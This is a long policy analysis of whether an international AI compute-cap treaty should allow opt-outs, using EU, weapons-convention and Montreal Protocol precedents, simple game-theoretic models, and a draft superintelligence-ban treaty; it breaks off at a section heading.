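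The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a similar choice, because they can sign its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security separately. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Since xAI objected strongly to the copyright rules, it would probably have rejected an all-or-nothing code. The option to sign a single chapter therefore seems to have secured its commitment on the most serious risks. Meta had the same option but signed none of the chapters.

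This is weaker evidence for treaty opt-outs than it looks, because the code is a way to show compliance with the AI Act, which applies to both companies whether or not they sign it. No such law would apply to a state that opted out of a compute cap.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has a much longer record. States adopted it in 1980 as a framework, and it now has five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A state has to accept at least two protocols when it joins and can refuse the rest. The convention has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

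The United States joined in 1995, accepting two protocols but not the one on incendiary weapons. In 2009 it accepted that protocol, with a reservation, and two others. This is a fairly good example of a state taking on more obligations after joining on partial terms, though it took 14 years and membership may not have been the cause.

Being able to choose among protocols did not help much in November 2026. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons. Halfway through that month's review conference in Geneva, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference made decisions by consensus, and the United States and Russia had both pushed for weaker wording.

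*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority retreated during the last night. They gave up the word "protocol", then offered to negotiate an instrument and decide its legal force later. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Because this requires consensus, either Russia or the United States can block binding rules later.

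Both countries had the right to refuse a protocol, but that did not make them willing to let others write one. They may have expected a new protocol to stigmatise weapons that they wanted to keep, or other governments to judge them by it even if they stayed out. In an AI treaty, any state that received an opt-out would need to promise not to block the others, as Britain and Denmark did, and the full members would need a rule letting them adopt the final stage by their own vote.

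Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a framework convention for AI, with protocols to fill in the details later. They warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective and recommend including specific obligations from the start where states already agree. In late 2026, incident reporting is probably the most promising candidate for such an obligation, since the United States and China have already accepted a basic version of it.

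### Whether the reluctant state would be unbound anyway

Critics object that an opt-out exempts the state that most needs to be bound. Supporters reply that without the opt-out the state would not join, so it would still be unbound and the other members would not get its reports either. This is a good reply if the state would really stay out, but a government that wants an exemption has an incentive to exaggerate its reluctance. Britain's threat at Maastricht, for instance, was weaker than it sounded.

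Suppose that refusing the exemption would lead the state to become a full member with probability p, and otherwise to stay outside. Let F be the value of the treaty to the other states with it as a full member, O the value with it as an opted-out party, and N the value without it. Refusing is the better gamble if

pF + (1 − p)N > O, or equivalently p > (O − N) / (F − N)

If F is 100, O is 20 and N is 0, the other states should refuse the opt-out whenever they see more than a 20% chance that the reluctant state will give in. So if reports and inspections are worth much less than a limit on the leading developer, supporters of the opt-out have to be quite confident that the state would stay out, and showing that it probably would is not enough.

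Trump's stated opposition to strong AI regulation is a good reason to expect the current American government to refuse the final stage. There is much less reason to expect the same of its successors. An exemption with no expiry date, like the British and Danish ones, would also cover later governments that might have accepted the final stage.

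## The case that opt-outs weaken compliance by full members

Supporters of opt-outs compare exempting a state with having it refuse the treaty, but critics doubt their assumption that full members will keep their own promises in either case. A government that has accepted a compute cap may become less willing to honour it while an exempt rival trains larger models, even if the rival files every incident report on time.

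Opt-outs might weaken compliance by full members in five ways. Restraint by the full members achieves less when one state does not take part, and they sacrifice more if that state is a competitor. They have no legal grounds for complaint against a state that is only using its exemption. Other governments can cite the exemption when they ask for one of their own, and opponents of the treaty can use it in domestic politics. Careful drafting can fix some of these problems much more easily than others.

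### Less benefit and more competition

An invented example shows how lost benefits and competition affect a government's decision to comply. Four states can each restrain their AI development. Each state that does so lowers its own payoff by 3 per period and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 2. No state will restrain itself alone, because it would lose 3 and gain only 2. If all four restrain themselves, each gets 4 × 2 − 3 = 5.

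Suppose that a violation ends all restraint, so that everyone then gets 0. A violator saves the cost and enjoys the restraint of the other three for one period, so it gets 3 × 2 = 6 once. Whether that is tempting depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a government puts on next period's payoff compared with this period's. Complying for ever is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² and so on, which adds up to 5 / (1 − δ). The government complies if

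5 / (1 − δ) ≥ 6, or equivalently δ ≥ 1 − 5/6 = 0.17

If one state opts out, each of the three full members gets 3 × 2 − 3 = 3, and a violator gets 4. The state that opted out gets 6 in every period, twice as much as a full member. If each full member also loses 1.5 per period in sales, investment or military position to this unrestrained rival, it gets only 1.5 from complying. A violator still gets 4 because it competes freely again and avoids that loss.

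| | A member gets each period | A violator gets once | Lowest δ at which members comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four states restrained | 5 | 6 | 0.17 |
| One state opted out | 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
| One opted out, and each member loses 1.5 to it | 1.5 | 4 | 0.63 |

Losing the fourth state's contribution raises the threshold only a little. Most of the increase comes from competition, though this depends on the value chosen for competition.

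The example may understate the loss of benefit, because it assumes that each member's restraint is still worth 2 to everyone. If the main danger comes from the world's most capable model, restraint by three states adds little safety while a fourth continues development. With a benefit of 1.2 instead of 2, and no competitive loss, each of the three members gets 0.6, a violator gets 2.4, and the threshold is 0.75. At a benefit of 1 or less, the three would gain nothing from the treaty even if nobody cheated.

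An interest rate of 5% a year corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.95, which is above all three thresholds in the table. But δ also has to reflect the chance that next period's payoffs will still depend on the treaty. If ministers see a 40% chance that within a year the treaty will have collapsed anyway, or that some country will have gained a lead which restraint cannot undo, their effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. They would then break the cap if the exempt state were a serious competitor, but otherwise keep to it. Slower detection would also raise the thresholds, to 0.41, 0.50 and 0.79 if inspectors took two periods to notice a violation.

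Environmental economists call a similar effect leakage. Barrett explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that when only some countries cut their emissions, carbon-intensive industries gain an advantage in the others, whose emissions then rise. After the United States announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, Canada and Japan worried about leakage and insisted on generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorb. Because they got easier obligations before accepting any, no compliance record would show a violation. It is harder to estimate how much ground a restrained state would lose in AI, though researchers have tried to do so with published models of AI races.

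### No lawful ground for punishment

If a full member trains a model above the cap, the others can protest, suspend their own obligations or apply any penalties in the treaty. But an opted-out party can train the same model without breaking a promise, because the others agreed to this in writing.

A state outside the treaty has broken no promise either, but a treaty can include measures against such states, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties. A state that opts out is still a party, so those measures would not apply to it, and it would be unlikely to sign a text that penalised it for using its exemption.

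This affects full members because the penalties for staying out and for cheating are closely related, as Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. In his analysis, the largest violation a treaty needs to deter is a member behaving exactly as it would have outside the treaty. A credible penalty large enough to stop states from staying out will therefore also stop members from cheating. When Russia threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol, the other parties signaled that they would restrict trade with it, much as they had threatened to do with states that stayed out.

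A treaty that exempts a leading AI power does not apply this penalty to the state where it matters most. The full members could still write a separate penalty for violators, but a violator could reasonably ask why it should be punished for training a model smaller than the exempt state's. The exempt state would also have no duty to help enforce the cap, and it might sell chips to the violator or host its companies' training runs.

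Full members could still put pressure on states that opt out, because governments can lawfully withhold favours they never promised. The United States, for example, restricts China's access to advanced chips without accusing it of breaching any AI treaty. Severe penalties are also hard to impose on anyone, including full members, because they usually hurt the states that impose them. Barrett thinks the threat under the Montreal Protocol was credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to non-members.

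### Precedents and domestic opponents

One exemption can lead to requests for others. Britain objected to including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights in the Lisbon Treaty of 2007, so the other governments gave it a protocol that limited how the Charter applied. According to von Ondarza (2013) in *Strengthening the Core or Splitting Europe?*, Poland later obtained the same terms and the Czech Republic asked for them. The European Parliament rejected the change needed to add the Czechs, and the protocol did not cover them when he wrote.

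However, a government can get an EU opt-out only through a treaty change that every member ratifies, and von Ondarza finds that governments have used opt-outs only as a last resort in major negotiations. Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2023), in *Cascading opt-outs?*, examined whether exemptions spread when the EU is under stress. They compared events in two crises with estimates of what would have happened otherwise. During the euro crisis, the EU made major institutional changes, and exemptions grew. During the migration crisis, members could not agree on a thorough asylum reform, and exemptions stayed about the same. So crises do not seem to spread opt-outs by themselves, but new treaties and laws tend to reproduce and extend existing ones.

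For an AI treaty, the risk would be greatest during the original negotiations, before any government has committed, and whenever the parties wanted to tighten the cap. If the United States obtained an exemption, China would have an obvious argument for one too.

An exemption would also help the treaty's opponents within full member states. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that if the United States accepts limits on its AI industry, other countries will catch up or even race ahead. They believe that AI safety agreements will never bind illiberal states, and that countries cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. If China had an opt-out and the United States did not, American opponents could cite the exemption itself instead of having to predict that China would cheat. Opponents in Beijing could do the same if the exemption were American.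 Even Dario Amodei shared some of this concern when he slowed down Anthropic's work.

There is little direct evidence on how an exemption affects opinion in the countries that do not have one. Malang and Schraff (2024), in *How differentiated integration shapes the constraining dissensus*, compared EU members that obtained voluntary treaty opt-outs between 1994 and 2018 with similar members that did not. After an opt-out, a country's parties became more Eurosceptic on average and its public wanted slower integration. Malang and Schraff also cite research in which trust in the EU rose when a country got an exemption it had asked for, so people may view the EU more favourably and still want less integration. These results weaken the hope that an exempt state will gradually come to accept the final stage, but they provide very little evidence about whether the full members would keep their promises.

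### If any state could opt out

If the precedent spread so far that any state could opt out on demand while the others carried on, even a very patient government would want to opt out. In the four-state example, a full member gets 5 and could get 6 by opting out, because the other three would still restrain themselves. A violator gets 6 only once, but a state that opts out gets it in every period.

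With three members left, each gets 3 and could get 4 by leaving. With two left, each gets 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. If one of these two left, the other would be giving up 3 for a benefit of 2 and would stop, so the leaver would get 0. Membership therefore shrinks from four to two. The combined payoff of all four states falls from 20 to 10, and the two that opted out get 8 of that 10.

This assumes that each state takes the others' membership as given. A state that expected a second departure soon after its own would compare 5 with 4 and might stay.

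Competition makes the treaty less rewarding for its members, but it also discourages further exits. If each member loses 1.5 to an unrestrained rival, a two-member treaty is worse than none, since 4 − 3 − 1.5 = −0.5. A second state would therefore gain nothing by leaving, because the treaty would collapse, so membership stays at three.

Environmental treaties face the same difficulty. No court can force a state to join or stay, so a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) analysed such treaties with two models and concluded from both that when many countries share a resource, a treaty can do little better than no cooperation.

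The UN's food and agriculture agency, FAO, works through a simple version of his approach. Each of N identical countries chooses how much pollution, q, to cut, and receives

wQ − cq²/2

where Q is the total cut by all countries, w is the value to each country of one unit of it, and c determines how quickly the cost rises. A country acting alone sets q = w/c. If k countries sign a treaty and maximise their combined benefit, each of them sets q = kw/c. They cut more when another country joins and less when one leaves, which is a mild punishment for leaving. Comparing what a member gets inside with what it would get outside, and cancelling the terms that appear in both, it stays if

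k²/2 ≥ k² − 2k + 3/2, or equivalently (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0

The number of countries, N, cancels out of the calculation, so a treaty with more than three members will not last whether ten countries pollute or 190 do. In FAO's ten-country illustration, a fourth country would get 5,600 inside the treaty and 6,200 outside it. With three members, the ten countries together achieve only about 12% of the gain that full cooperation would bring. Different assumptions about costs and benefits can support a larger treaty, but in this model many countries sign only when cooperation would gain them very little.

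Fewer states matter for AI than for pollution. If only two or three countries can train frontier models, even a three-member agreement could cover all of them, which makes Barrett's result less discouraging for AI. But exempting one of those countries would leave a large part of frontier development unrestrained.

*Flexible Integration*, a theoretical paper on clubs such as the EU, finds that optional participation works better than a common rule when members differ a lot and their choices have little effect on each other. Schimmelfennig likewise argues that differentiated integration is most feasible when insiders and outsiders have little effect on each other. The AI powers differ a lot, but what one of them builds could affect all the others.

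The best arrangement in *Flexible Integration* combines rules on mandatory participation and on a minimum number of participants. In the four-state example, a clause ending the final stage if fewer than three members remained would prevent the second departure, because the departing state would get 0 instead of 4. The clause would work only if the last two members actually stopped, and they might continue because each could still get 1 by doing so.

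### Why a good compliance record can mislead

If an AI treaty with an opt-out took effect and every full member obeyed the cap, that would not necessarily refute the critics, for a reason given by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states mostly comply with treaties even with little enforcement. Those scholars concluded that most violations come from unclear rules, weak administration or social and economic changes beyond a government's control, and that threats of punishment are of little use.

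Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign. If states avoid treaties that would need enforcing, compliance will be high no matter how important enforcement is. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

A compliance rate does not measure a treaty's depth, which "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" defines as how far the treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In the paper's model of two countries cutting tariffs, deeper cuts bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. Both countries start with tariffs of 100% and have a discount factor of 0.95. Threatening to suspend the agreement for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5%, but even a threat to end it permanently cannot protect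 a cut of more than about 37%.

One of their real cases concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on how much oil ships could discharge at sea had little success. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain or turn away ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but compliance was almost perfect. Here a good record did reflect a demanding obligation, backed by a serious penalty.

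If an opt-out weakens the full members' commitment, the damage may appear in the terms of the final stage before it appears in any violations. Governments worried about an exempt competitor could insist on a looser cap, such as 10²⁸ operations instead of 10²⁶, and then obey it for years without effort. Barrett noted in 2008 that compliance with the UN's framework convention on climate change was perfect, but that the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. Judging an opt-out by its results would require comparing how strict the final stage was with how strict it would have been without the exemption, which can be estimated but not observed.

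### What a narrow exemption would fix

Supporters of opt-outs have two good replies. A treaty can name the exempt state, as the Maastricht protocols did, so that no other party can opt out on demand. Full members may also keep to the cap for their own safety, whatever a rival does.

Naming the exempt state does prevent the slide from four members to two, at least legally. Full members could still withdraw after giving notice, and the others would probably carry on without them, so withdrawal would work much like an opt-out on demand. The example's threat to end all restraint after a violation is not very believable, because the three remaining states would get 3 each by continuing and 0 by stopping. Barrett points out that the standard results, in which sufficiently patient states can sustain any agreement, assume that the states cannot renegotiate it. When three or more states can renegotiate,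 full cooperation may be impossible. Still, a state that withdrew would lose the incident reports and inspection rights that an opted-out party keeps, so limiting the exemption to one named state does make leaving less attractive to the others.

The reply about safety holds to the extent that restraint protects the state practising it. If a government feared that its own companies would lose control of a model above the cap, and valued avoiding that at more than 3 in the example, it would restrain itself without a treaty. Downs and colleagues accept that deeper cooperation can happen without much enforcement when incentives change this way. They think that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. The slowdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 are some evidence that restraint can seem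 worthwhile without a treaty, though companies are not governments. But the more the members would have restrained themselves anyway, the less the treaty adds. A government might also change its mind if the exempt state trained far above the cap for two years and nothing went wrong.

The replies answer most of the argument from precedent. Governments could still demand matching terms during the original negotiations or a later revision, but they could not exempt themselves between the two.

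However the clause is worded, full members still face the loss of benefit and the competitive loss, because both come from what the exempt state does. These losses weaken compliance unless the safety motive outweighs them. Supporters of opt-outs can still answer that full members would suffer both losses if that state had never joined.

There is also still no lawful ground for punishment, and domestic opponents still have their argument. Both problems depend more directly on the opt-out, because the leaders of the full members would have signed a text allowing a rival to do what they had given up. Voters may find that harder to accept than a rival's refusal to join. This is a real drawback of opt-outs, but probably a smaller one than the competitive loss, which in the example raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.63.

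## The case for a common final obligation with different timetables

Some people who accept most of these criticisms still want reluctant states inside an AI treaty. They would give these states more time, and perhaps help with their costs, but every party would eventually have to accept the final stage. A state that refused to join would lose access to something it needs.

Full members could defend this arrangement at home more easily than an opt-out. A government that restrained its companies first could tell voters that the rival had to accept the same cap by a fixed date, and it would have legal grounds to complain if the rival missed that date. Until the cap applied, though, the rival could do as much damage as a party that had opted out, so a lot depends on how long the delay lasts and what the rival may do in the meantime. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay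 for developing countries.

### How the Montreal Protocol brought in developing countries

Refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam once contained CFCs, the chemicals that did most of the damage to the ozone layer. In 1987 the industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the century. The preamble to *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (PacLII, 1987) mentions elimination only as the "ultimate objective". The parties set a binding deadline for elimination in 1990 and brought it forward in 1992.

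They could do this by vote. Tightening the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers takes two-thirds of the parties, including majorities of both the developing countries and the others, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. A country that had agreed only to the mild limits of 1987 could have to give up the chemical altogether. A government as wary of global governance as the current American one would probably object to such a rule in an AI treaty.

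Under the original wording in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 5*, a developing country could apply every limit ten years late if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. It had to stay within 0.3 kilograms in the meantime, but this ceiling was generous. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, nearly a third of world use in 1986. To help supply these countries, the other parties could produce somewhat more than their own limits allowed, which gave developing countries less reason to build factories.

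China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because they wanted help with the cost of switching to substitutes. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund, which industrial countries pay into according to the UN's scale of payments. Under the amended text in NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987), the fund covers "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying. It started with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in projects.

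The amended text also acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on receiving this money and the necessary technology. If inadequate help prevents a country from complying, it can notify the other parties, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have met to discuss the problem. Ten years after the signing, Down To Earth complained in *Widening the gap* that new amendments placed a heavy burden on developing countries and that the protocol had never dealt properly with their need for new technology.

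Countries that stayed out faced the trade restrictions in UNEP's *Article 4*. From 1990 the parties banned imports of the main CFCs from non-parties, and from 1993 they banned exports to them. They also listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, that non-parties could no longer sell to them. A non-party could keep trading in the chemicals if it obeyed the same limits as the parties and reported its data, so the penalty depended on a country's conduct rather than on whether it had signed.

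Under another rule in the same article, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, even if it has joined the protocol. Drafters of an AI treaty could use similar wording to apply trade limits to a party that opts out.

The timetables vary by chemical:

| | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Zero from 1996 | Zero from 2010 |
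| HCFCs, the first substitutes | Zero from 2020, with a small allowance until 2030 | Zero from 2030, with a small allowance until 2040 |
| HFCs, later substitutes that warm the climate | 15% of an earlier level from 2036 | 20% from 2045, or 15% from 2047 for a second group |

The ten-year delay for CFCs became fourteen years because the industrial countries moved their own deadline from 2000 to 1996. The final obligation for HFCs is not quite the same for everyone, since most developing countries may stop at 20%.

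Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and by 2009 every member of the UN had ratified it. The parties have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The delay allowed to developing countries did some harm, since production in China and India rose during the 1990s before it fell. There was also at least one serious violation after the delay ended. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then dropped quickly.

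This is a very good record, but the largest producers went first, and the countries that received extra time had used little of the chemicals. With AI, the reluctant state is likely to be one of the leaders, and giving a leader more time is much more dangerous.

### The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues

The most detailed AI treaty built on a common obligation is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods could lead to human extinction. The draft bans superintelligence everywhere and defines it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

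Since nobody can predict exactly when training would produce such a system, the draft sets limits well short of it. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit the cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier would reach in about seven hours. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need none. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

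The draft also prohibits research into more efficient training, which would otherwise let developers train increasingly capable models under the same cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

Parties would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the equipment for making them. Selling them other advanced chips would require authorisation, and the draft counts any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced. That technology dates from about 2011, so the restriction could affect phones and cars as well as data centres. Outsiders could still rent chips inside member countries, under inspection, although Scher and colleagues note that the parties could ban this as well.

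Staying out would also be dangerous. If there were credible evidence that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, any party could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the withdrawal terms they could find in earlier treaties.

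The main incentive to join is that members could keep making and using AI chips for permitted purposes, such as running existing models. Scher and colleagues also mention security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and propose economic sanctions if these incentives are not enough. They expect nearly every other country to join once the United States and China have.

An appendix describes one way of getting there in six stages:

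1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about important AI systems each year, and notify each other before major training runs. Other countries start sharing some information voluntarily.
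3. They lead negotiations on the limits and test methods of inspection.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and on its social and political effects.
6. They put the solutions into practice.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 covers a small part of the second stage. Scher and colleagues present the sequence as a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it outright. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against taking smaller steps first because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late.

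The agreement has a common final obligation, since no state could stop permanently at an early stage. But its timetable would barely vary between states once it takes effect. Every party would have 120 days to register its large clusters and move them into declared facilities.

A longer delay would be risky partly because of the estimated threefold annual progress. If that trend continued for ten years, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which the draft requires any oversight. Even two years would reduce the number of operations needed ninefold. A delay as long as Montreal's would therefore be close to a permanent exemption for a leading AI power. A country with little AI industry could have the ten years at much less risk, if it did not import large numbers of chips during that time.

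### A limit that depends on an audit

A reluctant state might find a conditional limit easier to accept. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require models above a compute threshold to undergo audits by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause, but the treaty would not forbid training runs of any particular size.

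Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, but do not choose one themselves. They reject an exemption in several of those proposals that would let an international laboratory train models nobody else may train. Their treaty would ideally cover military models too, and they think it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

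To attract other members, they favour trade incentives and sharing the benefits of AI. Under one proposal they discuss, by Robert Trager and colleagues, an international organisation would certify countries that meet its standards. To be certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

This treaty has less need of an opt-out, because a government that believes its companies' models are safe can expect them to pass the tests. But that depends on who decides whether a model passes. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that national institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, in which case other institutes would have to accept the results. If the American institute always found American models acceptable, the United States would never have to pause, and its obligation would amount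 to an opt-out.

The limits of current testing make this worse. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, so even an honest auditor would often have to rely on judgment. Letting foreign institutes join the tests would help, but it would require the access to frontier models that a reluctant state is least likely to grant.

### Clauses that could limit an opt-out

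If a leading AI power will not join without an exemption, negotiators could still borrow from these treaties to make the exemption temporary or conditional. Each of the following clauses addresses some of the five routes to weaker compliance: lost benefits, competition, the lack of lawful grounds for punishment, precedent and domestic opposition.

- An expiry date. The exemption could end after two years unless every full member agreed to renew it. This mainly addresses precedent and domestic opposition, because other governments would have less to ask for and opponents could no longer complain of a permanent advantage. It reduces competition only if the period is short. The exempt state could also withdraw when its time ran out. Montreal's parties could leave on a year's notice once the first limits had bound them for four years.
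- A duty not to exceed a stated capability. This is the equivalent of Montreal's ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person. The full members might keep to 10²⁶ operations, for example, while the exempt state promised not to pass 10²⁸ or train a model that could do most AI research without human help. It addresses lost benefits and competition, and it provides lawful grounds for punishment if the state breaks its promise.
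- Inspection on the same terms as full members. Inspectors would not slow the exempt state down, but they would show the others how far ahead it was. This could reduce the fear of competition and weaken domestic opponents who claimed that the rival was hiding something. A refusal to admit inspectors would also be a breach.
- Benefits tied to the stage accepted. The exempt state could receive incident reports and test results but have no right to buy chips from full members, following Montreal's rule for each chemical. The economist William Nordhaus's "climate club", whose members would put tariffs on outsiders, relies on the same principle. This clause addresses competition and precedent, since an exemption would cost something. It also partly makes up for the lack of lawful punishment, because members could withhold a benefit without accusing anyone of a violation.
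- Entry into force only when named states join. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries responsible for two-thirds of 1986 consumption. If the United States had an exemption from an AI treaty, the final stage could wait until China had accepted it. This limits lost benefits and competition, because no government has to restrain its companies until enough of its rivals do. But every state on the list could then prevent the final stage from starting.
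- Release of members if the opted-out party crosses a threshold. Full members could suspend the cap if inspectors found that the exempt state had trained a model above an agreed level. This addresses competition and domestic opposition, because a government could promise voters that their country would not fall too far behind.

Of these, the duty not to exceed a stated capability is probably the most valuable, because it limits what the exempt state does. This separate, looser limit would suit a government that objects to a strict cap, but not a government that objects to any cap.

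The release clause is the riskiest because, if the full members used it, several states would be training the models that the treaty was meant to prevent. In the earlier four-state example, each full member gets 3 per period, minus what it loses to the rival, and gets 0 if all restraint ends. Using the release would therefore make sense only if that loss exceeded 3. The exempt state gains 6 per period from the others' restraint, so it would have a reason to stay below the threshold, but only if it believed that they would use the release.

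An AI opt-out with all six clauses would be much closer to a derogation than to the British and Danish opt-outs, and the reluctant state might well refuse it. If it did, the other governments would at least learn that it wanted a permanent and unlimited exemption, which they might value very differently from a temporary one.

### When the reluctant state controls the supply

Penalties for outsiders work only if the members control something that outsiders need. The Montreal Protocol's early members included the main producers of CFCs and the richest markets for refrigerators and air conditioners, so a small country that stayed out had a lot to lose. Such penalties may not work for an AI treaty, because the members could depend on the state that stays out.

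The supply of AI chips is concentrated enough for an embargo. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs most of the chips and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that are critical for making them. But Nvidia is American, so if the United States stayed out, the members would be threatening to withhold chips from the country where most of them are designed.

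Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off the United States by themselves, but it would be very surprising if either tried. ASML's machines contain important American components, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence.

China is more vulnerable to an embargo, but it has responded to years of American restrictions by developing its own chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that this emerging industry already produced some notable AI chips. A treaty embargo would give Beijing more reason to invest in it. An embargo also would not take away the chips a state already had, which remain useful for a few years, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

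Scher and colleagues largely avoid the problem by assuming that the United States and China lead the agreement together. They estimate that an American pause on its own would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so their agreement needs both countries from the start. Their draft still gives both countries considerable protection from punishment. Initially, only the two countries would sit on the council that rules on violations, and it could act only by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. The companion version has 15 council members who decide by majority vote, which removes the veto but would make the treaty less attractive to the United States and China.

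Under either version, the main restraint on the United States and China would be each one's wish to see the other stop, backed by the threat of sabotage or military action. An embargo would add little. It would work much better on the many countries that have to import their chips, and for them a common obligation with a longer timetable looks better than an opt-out. If the United States or China refuses the final stage, the other governments have no comparable penalty to impose and must again choose between a limited exemption and a treaty without that state.

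## Whether the benefits of the final stage can be withheld from those who stay out

Full members of an AI treaty would lose much less from an opt-out if the exempt state eventually gave it up. Supporters of opt-outs hope this would happen, and critics doubt it. Who is right depends largely on whether the full members could withhold something the exempt state wanted.

### Kölliker's six types of good

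Kölliker (2001), in *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union*, studied what happens when some EU members cooperate more closely and others refuse. He argued that the chance of the others joining later depends strongly on what kind of good the cooperation produces. A good is excludable if members can deny it to everyone else. It also matters what happens when one more state uses the good. This may leave less for the others, make no difference to them, or make the good more valuable to them, which economists call a network effect. Combining these properties gives six types:

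| Type | Can members exclude others? | Effect of one more user on the rest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludable network good | Yes | Helps them | A shared currency |
| Club good | Yes | None | A film in a cinema |
| Private good | Yes | Leaves them less | Grants from a common budget |
| Non-excludable network good | No | Helps them | A technical standard that anyone may use |
| Public good | No | None | National defence |
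| Common-pool resource | No | Leaves them less | A stock of fish |

The film, national defence and fish examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. According to Holzinger and Schimmelfennig, excludability is the main influence in Kölliker's theory and rivalry is secondary, so the table is ordered from the strongest pull on outsiders to the weakest.

A simple formula shows why the two ends of the table differ so much. Suppose a reluctant state would lose k by adopting the members' policy, after counting whatever good its own contribution does it. It gets a benefit w from each of the n members only if it joins, and gains d at each member's expense only if it stays out. Anything it gets in both cases cancels out. It joins if

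n(w − d) > k

Suppose k is 6. With a shared currency, w might be 1 and d zero, so the state joins once there are more than six members. With cleaner air, w and d are both zero, so it never joins. With taxes on mobile capital, w might be zero and d 1, because investors move their money from the members to the low-tax outsider. If there are ten members, joining would cost that outsider 10 in lost investment on top of the original 6, and each new member would add 1 to the loss.

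Wohlgemuth and Brandi (2006) similarly argue in *Strategies of Flexible Integration and Enlargement of the European Union* that outsiders have more reason to join a free-trade area as it grows, whereas a free rider outside a treaty like the Kyoto Protocol is better off as more states sign it.

### The four European cases

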